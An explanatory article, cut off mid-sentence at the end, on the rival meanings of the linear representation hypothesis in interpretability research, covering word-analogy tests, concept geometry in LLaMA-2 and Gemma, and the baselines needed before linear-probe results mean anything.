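# What "linearly represented" means: rival formulations of the linear representation hypothesis

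## The hypothesis, its origin and its four senses

The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that neural networks encode properties of their inputs as directions in the space of their internal activity. On this view, a language model has one direction for whether a text is in French and another for whether it is about a woman or a man. Vector arithmetic would then be enough to read these properties out of the model or change them. Much of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, assumes the hypothesis is true.

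The meaning of the hypothesis is less settled. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) counted at least three interpretations of "linear representation". A further interpretation concerns sums of vectors. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and recalled soon setting aside the question of whether it was true in order to work out what it meant.

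### From text to next-word probabilities

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, or vector, and computes a new one. The activation, written h, is the vector that the network computes for a given input at a given layer and position.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one, the token embedding h₀. Each layer then adds to this vector instead of replacing it. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position on its own. If Aₖ and Mₖ stand for what the two blocks of layer k contribute, the activation after n layers is

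h = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation in this form, which leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computation itself but lets all the layers exchange information. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones.

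The last step, from vector to prediction, uses the inner product. The inner product of two vectors, ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so ⟨(5, 2), (1, −1)⟩ = 5 − 2 = 3. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles (orthogonal), and for vectors of fixed length it is largest when they point the same way.

Every token y in the model's vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y). The model scores y by the inner product of γ(y) with the final activation, which Park and colleagues write λ(x) and call the embedding vector of the context x. (It is a different thing from the token embedding h₀ at the other end of the network, though both go by the name "embedding".) A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

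P(y | x) = exp⟨λ(x), γ(y)⟩ / Σ exp⟨λ(x), γ(y′)⟩,

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "king" and "queen", with scores of 2 and 3. The exponentials are about 7.4 and 20.1, and the model would give "king" 27% and "queen" 73%. Only the gap between the scores counts. Scores of 12 and 13 would give the same two percentages.

### Features and the tools for finding them

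A feature is a property of the input that the network may encode. It can be either present or absent, or present to some degree. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", whose features include being about tennis, naming two particular players, describing an event in England, and reporting a decisive victory.

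Mathematically, a feature is a function from texts to numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) stresses that a feature can therefore exist independently of any language model. Barez and colleagues instead call the unit of information a "concept" and use "feature" for the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to it. Two papers can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree on whether a feature is something in the text or something in the model.

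A vector's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 3) have the same direction, and (−1, −1) has the opposite one. In the loosest version of the hypothesis, the more of a feature the text has, the further its activation lies along that feature's direction.

Three tools recur in the experiments. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a feature from activations. Its weights form a probe vector b, and its reading is the inner product ⟨b, h⟩, often with a constant added.

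A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activation as it runs to change the output. A French steering vector, for example, should turn an English continuation into a French one without changing the topic.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few of them. The features aren't specified in advance, so people work out afterwards what each vector stands for.

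### From word arithmetic to a named hypothesis

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied word vectors from a recurrent network, an earlier design that processes text one word at a time. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by nearly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars".

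To test this, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", all about grammar (plurals, possessives, verb forms and comparatives). They computed b − a + c from the three word vectors and answered with the word whose vector was closest in angle to the result. Their best vectors, 1,600 numbers long, got 39.6% right, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. The famous example, in which King − Man + Woman lands very near Queen, illustrated the method. They tested relations of meaning separately, by measuring how well the vectors ranked word pairs as examples of a relation.

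Other researchers came to study directions in different ways. According to Garg and colleagues, Alain and Bengio showed in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of cats or dogs more easily from deeper layers of vision models. Starting in 2023, several groups steered language models by shifting their activations along chosen directions.

The term "linear representation hypothesis" was rare until 2024. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) used Google Scholar to count the papers that use it. They found three from before 2022, including a 1976 psychology paper on whether people picture numbers along an imaginary line, then 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Many of these papers don't test the hypothesis. By the survey's classification, a substantial fraction cite it as a reason for using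 probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

Lee and colleagues trace the surge to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The main subject of that paper is superposition, the storing of more features than an activation has dimensions, and the definition comes on the way there. A representation is "linear if features correspond to directions in activation space". Elhage and colleagues then give each feature fᵢ a direction Wᵢ, and add that when features f₁, f₂ and so on are active with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the network represents them by the sum

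x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

This definition makes two claims. The first, about shape, is that each feature has a direction and so takes up a line rather than a plane or a circle. The second, about combination, is that active features add up, which could be true even if some features needed a plane. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition conflates the two.

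Elhage and colleagues go beyond this definition in the surrounding argument. They cite the king and queen arithmetic as evidence, which concerns differences between words. They also say that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking an inner product with the activation and so can pick out a feature in a single step. This claim is about reading a feature, whereas the definition was about storing it. Garg and colleagues quote this passage as an example of treating the two as equivalent.

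The paper cautions that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activation is linear, and even its linearity depends on what one takes the features to be.

Four years later, the hypothesis includes more claims. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a direction represents a concept, adding the direction to an activation can influence the model's behaviour, and projecting the activation onto it approximately measures the feature's strength. The sum of feature vectors appears under a strong version, which holds that all concepts, not just some, are best represented this way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims".

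### The four senses

We will name four members of that family. We write h(x) for the activation on input x and z(x) for the value of a feature on that input.

- Subspace sense: h(x₁) − h(x₀) = αv, with α > 0. Two inputs that differ only in the concept have activations that differ along one direction v, which is the same for every such pair.
- Decodability sense: ⟨b, h(x)⟩ ≈ z(x). A single inner product with the activation recovers the feature's value.
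- Additive sense: h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ. The activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.
- Intervention sense: P(W | h + c·s) rises with c, while P(Z | h + c·s) stays the same. Adding the vector s makes concept W more likely in the model's output and leaves any other concept Z, if it can vary freely of W, alone.

The formulas use four different letters, v, b, a and s, because nothing so far guarantees that the four vectors are the same or that a model with one of them has the others.

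The subspace sense uses counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words or contexts that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The condition α > 0 comes from Park and colleagues, who want the sign to show the direction of change, so that going from "king" to "queen" counts as the opposite of going from "woman" to "man". Looser versions let the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace instead of on a single line. The decodability sense can also be made stricter or looser. Garg and colleagues require the error to stay below a tolerance ε on every input in a stated set, and a claim of decodability means little unless it specifies both the tolerance and the set.

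The papers use different names for these senses. Park and colleagues call decodability "measurement", Garg and colleagues call it "linear accessibility", and Yao and colleagues call it "decoding". Garg and colleagues reserve the term "linear representation" for the additive sense, which Yao and colleagues classify under superposition and Park and colleagues do not include among their three interpretations. Yao and colleagues use "displacement" for what the others call a shared difference, and they include some steering vectors in this category because researchers often build them by subtracting one average activation from another.

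### Two features in two dimensions

An activation of two numbers is enough to show how the vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. Garg and colleagues draw such a case with the features "cat" and "happy". They call the vector that a feature contributes to the activation its representation vector, and the vector that reads the feature out its probe vector. Convenient coordinates are

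- for "cat", representation vector a₁ = (1, 0) and probe vector b₁ = (1, −1);
- for "happy", representation vector a₂ = (1, 1) and probe vector b₂ = (0, 1).

Each probe should give 1 on its own feature's representation vector and 0 on the other's. There are four inner products to check:

- ⟨b₁, a₁⟩ = 1·1 + (−1)·0 = 1
- ⟨b₁, a₂⟩ = 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0
- ⟨b₂, a₂⟩ = 0·1 + 1·1 = 1
- ⟨b₂, a₁⟩ = 0·1 + 1·0 = 0

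If a text has strength 3 for "cat" and strength 2 for "happy", its activation is 3·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (5, 2). The cat probe gives 5 − 2 = 3 and the happy probe gives 2, both correct. The probes are correct for any strengths z₁ and z₂, because the activation is then (z₁ + z₂, z₂), so the cat probe gives (z₁ + z₂) − z₂ = z₁ and the happy probe gives z₂. If the strength of "cat" goes up by one while the strength of "happy" stays fixed, the activation moves by (1, 0), whatever the two strengths were before.

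The two representation vectors are 45 degrees apart, not orthogonal, and each probe vector is 45 degrees from its own feature's representation vector. The readings are still exact because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector. Someone who found the vector (1, 0) and used it as a probe for "cat" would read 5 from this text instead of the correct 3. The extra 2 appears because this probe also picks up the text's happiness, an effect that Garg and colleagues call interference.

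## The subspace sense: a concept as a shared difference between activations

In the cat-and-happy example, adding one unit of "cat" moved the activation by (1, 0), whatever the strengths of "cat" and "happy" were beforehand. In the subspace sense, a concept is linearly represented if increasing it always moves the activation in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same distance.

### Pairs of words and pairs of contexts

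Park and colleagues give the definition twice, once for the unembedding vectors γ(y) and once for the final activations λ(x). They write male⇒female for the concept that turns "king" into "queen", and Y(0) and Y(1) for the two words of a counterfactual pair. The concept has an unembedding representation γ̄ if, for every such pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α·γ̄, with α > 0.

The factor α can vary from pair to pair. Suppose "king" lies at (1, 2), "queen" at (3, 3), "man" at (0, 1) and "woman" at (4, 3). The differences are (2, 1) and (4, 2), both positive multiples of (2, 1), so these two pairs fit the definition.

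The condition α > 0 keeps the differences on one half of a line, which Park and colleagues call a cone. If "aunt" minus "uncle" were (−2, −1), that difference would lie on the same line as the others but point the opposite way, from "queen" to "king", so the pair would be a counterexample. The cone fixes only a direction, so (2, 1) and (20, 10) represent the concept equally well.

Unembedding vectors are fixed parameters of the model, so this first definition concerns its vocabulary, and nobody has to run any text through the model to check it. The second definition concerns activations. Park and colleagues' example is the pair "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". People can judge whether two words differ only in gender, but for contexts the definition relies on the model's own predictions. Let W be the target concept and Z any concept that can vary freely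 of it. Language can vary freely of gender, for instance, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Two contexts with activations λ₀ and λ₁ count as a pair if

P(W = 1 | λ₁) > P(W = 1 | λ₀) and P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀).

The second context makes the target concept more likely without changing the odds of anything else. For example, the first context might give "king" 60%, "queen" 20%, "roi" 15% and "reine" 5%, and the second 20%, 60%, 5% and 15%. The female words go from 25% to 75%, while the French words have a fifth of the probability within each gender in both contexts. The concept has an embedding representation λ̄ if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄ for every such pair of contexts.

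Prompts that meet the second condition are hard to find. Park and colleagues therefore tested the shared difference only on words and calculated their context directions from the word directions.

### The alignment test on LLaMA-2

Real differences are never exactly parallel, so the direction has to be estimated. Park and colleagues averaged γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) over all their pairs for a concept and rescaled the result to length 1. They then projected each pair's difference onto that direction, using an inner product adjusted for the correlations among the model's word vectors.

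A pair's difference will align somewhat with the mean difference if the pair was used to compute that mean. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) showed in *Analogies minus analogy test* that if N differences of equal length have nothing in common, their average cosine with their own mean is still 1/√N, which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.5 for 4. Park and colleagues avoided this with a leave-one-out test, which compared each pair with a direction computed from all the other pairs. As a baseline, they projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs onto the concept's direction.

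The model was LLaMA-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The 27 concepts included verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation, countries and their capitals, and translation between languages. For 26 of them, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the concept's direction substantially better than the random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

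The samples were small, from 63 pairs for plurals down to 4 for pronouns and their possessives. Every word had to be a single token, which left 11 pairs for gender. Even "princess" was excluded, because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess" and has no vector for the whole word. Some of the remaining words were noisy. For example, the token for the French word "est" is also the start of "estuary".

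The result also falls well short of the definition, which requires every difference to lie exactly on one ray. Outperforming random pairs of words is a much weaker requirement, and research on word analogies had already shown how vectors can meet it without encoding the relation.

### What the analogy scores measured

By 2016 the analogy evidence looked both strong and fragile. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced a set of word vectors that, according to Lee and colleagues, got 75% on the original kind of analogy test. On BATS, a larger and more varied set from Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, GloVe scored below 30%. BATS has forty relations with fifty word pairs each. Fournier and colleagues broke down GloVe's results by type of relation:

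| Relation type in BATS | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Pairing consistency (chance = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (album, albums) | 64.5% | 22.4% | 0.860 |
| Word formation (begin, beginner) | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0.710 |
| World knowledge (Austria, Vienna) | 28.1% | 12.2% | 0.623 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.550 |

The first two columns differ in whether the words in the question can count as answers. For a question "a is to a* as b is to what?", the standard method excludes a, a* and b before it looks for the word nearest to b + a* − a. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, kept them as candidates and found that the nearest word was b, the starting point of the arithmetic, in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

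Excluding b from the candidate answers inflates the score because the next nearest word is often the right answer anyway. Suppose b = (1, 0, 0), its correct partner b* = (0.8, 0.6, 0), an unrelated word is at (0, 1, 0), and the offset from the other pair, a* − a, is (0, 0, 1). The offset from b to b* is (−0.2, 0.6, 0), which is at right angles to a* − a, so the two pairs share no direction. The sum b + a* − a is (1, 0, 1), and its cosine is 0.71 with b, 0.57 with b* and 0 with the unrelated word. With b excluded, b* is the nearest word and the question counts as correct.

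The algebra is the same in general. Write o for the borrowed offset a* − a and p for the true offset b* − b. Then

(b + o)·b* = b·b* + o·p + o·b.

The last term is the same for every candidate answer. Of the other two, only o·p concerns the shared direction, while b·b* is large whenever the two words are similar. Fournier and colleagues found that b·b* was the largest term in practice. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) likewise concluded that, with GloVe vectors, how close the words were carried far more information than the analogy.

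Linzen measured how often closeness to b alone gives the right answer. Ignoring a and a* and answering with b's nearest neighbour got 70% of the plurals right. Even subtracting the offset from b instead of adding it got 45%. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the offset is consistent, but it reduced accuracy on common capitals from 90% to 53%.

These are faults of the test, so the vectors could still contain shared directions. Fournier and colleagues checked by comparing the offsets with one another. But country names cluster in one region and capitals in another, so any step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even the step from France to Beijing. For the world-knowledge relations in word2vec, another widely used set of word vectors, true offsets had an average cosine of 0.198, while offsets between arbitrary words from mismatched categories averaged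 0.260.

To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs, keeping the same countries and capitals but matching them wrongly, and measured how often two true offsets were more parallel than two shuffled ones. This is the pairing consistency in the table. It is well above chance for grammar, so those regularities are real. It is much lower for world knowledge, where GPT-2's token embeddings score 0.513, barely distinguishable from chance.

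Park and colleagues' random word pairs control for less than a shuffled baseline does. Their result for country⇒capital shows that LLaMA-2 separates capitals from countries along a consistent direction, but a shuffled baseline would have been needed to tell whether the step from "Austria" leads to "Vienna" more than to another capital. Their results for verb forms and plurals are better supported, because the same types of relation passed the shuffled test in every set of vectors that Fournier and colleagues tried.

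### One direction or several

Thing⇒part might have failed because it had only 13 pairs. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (Proietti and Lenci, 2025) repeated the test on LLaMA-2 7B and its chat version with far more pairs, combining token vectors for words that the model splits into several tokens. About 70% of the differences had a positive projection onto the estimated part direction, but only 10% to 14% aligned with it better than the best random pair did.

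The results changed when they estimated separate directions for the parts of vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. Pairs had average projections of 32 to 44 on the direction for their own class and −2 to 9 on the others. The four directions were far from parallel.

One could say that the part relation occupies a subspace of four dimensions instead of a single line. That is a much weaker claim, as its predictions for a new pair show. If a concept has one direction v, the new difference is αv, and only its length is unknown. If the concept has a k-dimensional subspace, the difference is

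c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ,

with k unknown numbers that can be positive or negative. Two pairs could then have differences at right angles, or even opposite ones, without contradicting the claim. Any 13 differences fit into some subspace of 13 dimensions, so the looser version has no content unless k is well below the number of pairs and new pairs also stay inside. Some concepts may well need it, and the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle, are a candidate for two dimensions.

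The part relation does poorly even by the looser standard. Pairs for buildings projected only weakly onto the directions for vehicles, mammals and birds, so a subspace based on those three classes would have predicted little about buildings. There is no obvious reason to expect better results for a fifth class, such as furniture.

The directions within each class may not encode parthood either. Proietti and Lenci drew their 51 vehicle pairs from only seven vehicles. Each difference is a part minus a vehicle, so the average includes the negated vehicle vectors, and any new vehicle pair will align with it for that reason alone. Proietti and Lenci attribute the alignment mostly to similarity among the wholes. This is the same problem as with countries and capitals, and shuffling parts among the vehicles would test for it.

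### Concepts without an opposite

Some concepts don't come in counterfactual pairs. "King" pairs with "queen", but no word is just like "dog" except for not being an animal. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, an example from Lee and colleagues, has the same problem. Other concepts have more than two values. An animal can be a mammal, bird, reptile or fish, and these don't all lie along a single direction. Directions without lengths also don't help much in relating "animal" to "mammal", because adding two vectors requires knowing their lengths.

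In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to such cases. They start from the intervention sense. Adding the vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. If "dog" had a larger inner product with that vector than "cat", adding it would favour dogs over cats. So, for an exact representation, every animal word must have the same inner product b with the unit vector in the animal direction. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has an inner product of 0 with it. The missing length is b, so the animal vector is b times the unit vector.

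The contrast mammal⇒bird is then the bird vector minus the mammal vector. The shared difference, which was the definition for binary concepts, now follows from the vectors of the individual values. A concept with several values is a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of those values. Three values give a triangle and four a tetrahedron.

In a hierarchy of concepts, the vector for a category is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for its subcategories. For example, suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 3, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 3). The mammal and bird vectors each equal the animal vector plus a component of their own. The difference from mammal to bird is (0, −3, 3), whose inner product with the animal vector is 0, so making a text more about animals doesn't favour birds over mammals.

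To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. In the model Gemma-2B, the held-out nouns had projections near 1 on their own category's vector, while random words had projections near 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that a category's vector generalises to new words.

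As predicted, the parent vector was nearly orthogonal to the difference between the child and parent vectors, and replacing the parent with a random category r removed this orthogonality. But Lee and colleagues point out that this control was almost certain to give that result. Vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default, so ⟨child − r, r⟩ is about −⟨r, r⟩, which is never zero. A better control re-estimated each category vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The near-orthogonality remained with the real word vectors but not with shuffled ones. However, similar geometry can also appear for random concepts.

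Other researchers accept that models encode hierarchies but describe the geometry differently. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the geometry from how often words appear near each other in text. In that account, broad categories separate along the directions of greatest variation and finer ones along later directions, without requiring exact right angles. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that the extension defines a concept only by listing its members. Xiong instead assigns directions to attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs. "Bird" is then treated as the region where all the relevant attributes exceed their thresholds, so a concept can be built from linear features without having its own direction.

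Both papers by Park and colleagues cover only the output layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", a member of the category "baseball player".

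## The decodability sense, and why a successful linear probe can prove little

Unlike the subspace sense, which compares the activations of two inputs, the decodability sense applies to each activation on its own, so it also covers features without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual test is to train a linear probe. Probes succeed so often that a success means little without a baseline.

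### Recovering a value and separating two classes

In symbols, a probe vector b recovers a graded feature z within Garg and colleagues' tolerance ε on a set of inputs S if

|⟨b, h(x)⟩ − z(x)| < ε for every x in S.

A yes/no feature needs only a threshold t such that

⟨b, h(x)⟩ > t exactly when z(x) = 1.

The points where ⟨b, h⟩ = t form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. This hyperplane must separate every activation with the feature from every activation without it.

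If z is 0 or 1 and a probe recovers it within ½, then the threshold t = ½ separates the two classes. The converse fails. Suppose a probe outputs 0.1 and 0.2 on two texts without the feature, and 0.3 and 50 on two texts with it. The threshold 0.25 separates them, but no rescaling brings both 0.3 and 50 close to 1 while keeping 0.2 close to 0.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that covers both cases. It fixes a model, a layer, a feature, a distribution of inputs, a loss function (a rule for scoring errors) and a tolerance. The feature counts as linearly represented if some linear function of the activation, plus a constant, keeps the average loss within the tolerance. Because the loss is averaged, a feature can meet this definition even if the function fails completely on rare inputs. Garg and colleagues' definition does not allow this, because its condition must hold for "every x in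 S".

For example, suppose the activation h is a single number, and the network stores the number of questions in a text, z, as z². Texts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 questions then have activations 0, 1, 4 and 9. The linear reading with the smallest worst error is (h + 1)/3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 5/3 and 10/3, each off by 1/3. The count is therefore decodable at a tolerance of 0.4 but not at 0.3.

The same reading is perfect under a loss that only penalises answers that are wrong after rounding. On texts with at most one question, h itself is exactly right. If the set also includes texts with four questions, the smallest possible worst-case error rises to 1/2. These results differ even though the network stays the same. Results also depend on how the feature is described. Lee and colleagues recall that probes on a model of the board game Othello did far better with "mine or yours" than with "black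 or white".

### Cover's count of separable labellings

A yes/no probe has to put each of N activations on the correct side of a hyperplane. There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points with yes and no, and in 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of them a hyperplane can separate. For hyperplanes through the origin of an n-dimensional space, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem, the number is

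2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)],

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N−1. Most probes also have a constant, which frees the hyperplane from the origin. That works like one extra dimension, so a probe on d-dimensional activations has n = d + 1, a step that *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) also uses.

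The points must be in general position, which for a probe with a constant term means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. In the plane, no three may lie on one line. Four such points have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings give every pair of adjacent corners different labels.

If activations have 4,096 numbers, as in LLaMA-2 7B, then for N = 4,097 the sum includes every term and the count is 2⁴⁰⁹⁷, which is all of the labellings. This is because fitting the labels y₁, y₂ and so on exactly means solving 4,097 equations of the form ⟨b, hᵢ⟩ + c = yᵢ in 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 entries of b and the constant c. General position guarantees a solution. The yᵢ can be any numbers, so a probe can also fit arbitrary graded values exactly.

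Beyond 4,097 points, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most 4,096 heads. For N = 8,194, which means 8,193 tosses, this probability is exactly one half by symmetry. The share falls abruptly around this point, from more than 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400 and practically zero for 10,000. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that, as the dimension grows, the curve of this share against the number of points approaches a step at twice the dimension.

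A probe could therefore perfectly separate its 4,000 training sentences whatever their labels were. Fitting those labels also doesn't determine how a new sentence will be classified, because with so few points relative to the number of dimensions, a hyperplane that fits them can nearly always be chosen to put the new sentence on either side.

A linear probe may be able to fit fewer labellings of real activations than this. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that fewer labellings are separable when the points lie on lower-dimensional structures. If all activations lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, for example, the halfway mark for a probe with a constant would be 202 points instead of 8,194. But a little variation in the remaining directions is enough to restore general position. A hyperplane can then separate arbitrary labels,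 though only by exploiting tiny differences.

### What held-out data leaves open

The standard remedy is to test the probe on held-out data, meaning inputs not used in training. If every input has its own random label, a probe can fit the training labels but will do no better than chance on the new ones.

Linear probes sometimes fail this test. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports results for probes that distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets, each about one type of construction. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets with the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% with Qwen3-14B. Where they failed, accuracy was around 50%, the rate for guessing. So high dimension alone doesn't make everything decodable on new inputs.

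A probe can still succeed on held-out data for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. One is that the feature was already linearly readable in the input. Suppose we give every word a random vector e(w) and, without running any network, take the activation h for a film review to be the average of its words' vectors. Then ⟨b, h⟩ is the average of ⟨b, e(w)⟩ over the words, so the probe in effect gives each word a score. With 768 dimensions, we can choose b to give up to 768 words any scores we like, such as +1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "dreadful". The probe will classify many new reviews correctly because they use the same words.

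A probe may also succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the target. If the true sentences in a dataset are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about chemistry, a probe that detects topic will appear to detect truth. Testing it on held-out sentences from the same dataset won't reveal the error, because topic and truth are correlated there too.

*Excess Separability* (2026) faces this problem when it tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, since seen and unseen questions may also differ in wording. It requires two controls: a probe trained on random labels, and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences alone. In one test in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), the probe for moral content has to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage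 points.

The third explanation is that a nonlinear layer, even a random one, makes many functions linearly readable. Suppose two input properties, u and v, are each 0 or 1. No line in the plane separates the cases where exactly one is present from the other cases. But if the layer has a neuron that computes max(0, u + v − 1), which is 1 only when both are present, then the feature "exactly one is present" equals u + v minus twice the neuron's output. This is a linear function of u, v and that output.

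Any third number will do, even from a neuron not designed for this purpose, provided that the four points no longer lie in one plane. By Cover's count, all 16 labellings of four such points in three dimensions are linearly separable. Testing on new inputs doesn't reveal this, because every new input is one of the same four combinations.

### Random tags for words

Researchers knew by 2019 that probes could learn a task instead of revealing what a network had encoded. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily this happens. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads a word's activation and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these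 tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Each word has one random tag, shared by all its occurrences. If each occurrence got a fresh random tag instead, every probe would do no better than chance on held-out text, and subtracting the control accuracy would only subtract a constant. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes, but describe them more loosely as random labels for inputs.

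Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, on newspaper text. They compared its two layers with a version that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but had untrained recurrent layers. The table gives tagging accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Activations | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | MLP probe, accuracy | MLP probe, selectivity |
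|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on trained word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear and MLP probes are almost equally accurate on layer 1, but the MLP also predicts 92.8% of the random tags correctly, against 71.2% for the linear probe. This is a good argument for keeping probes linear, but linear probes also call for caution, because one that learns 71% of an arbitrary tagging can memorise a lot.

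In the table, selectivity is almost 11 points higher for layer 2 than for the untrained layers, which suggests that the probe relies less on word identity there. Accuracy is barely higher, so from accuracy alone one might conclude that training taught layer 2 nothing about parts of speech. The difference between trained and untrained layers is clearer on a task that depends more on context, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A probe that was linear in each of the two words' activations got 89.7% on layer 1 and 79.9% on the untrained version.

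Selectivity rests on Hewitt and Liang's reasoning that, since the tags are random, only the probe can be responsible for learning them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. It replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, so that the language model does the tagging, and it got 74.48% of random tags right. Selectivity would rank this method the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests ranked it the least able to learn a task by itself. If activations encode which word is present, they contain enough information to look up any word-level label, even a random one, so a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe.

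Later work adapted the design to other shortcuts. For graded features such as the location of a city, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and reports 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error on shuffled values. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the control, and a score of 1 means it makes no error.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To test for this, one control gives all activations from the same position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the true labels among the activations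 at each position.

All 50 probes at the main layers beat the stricter control. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, so these are large differences.

### Probes on untrained networks

Control tasks change the labels and keep the network. The complementary baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The method trains the same kind of probe on 100 randomised copies of the network and computes

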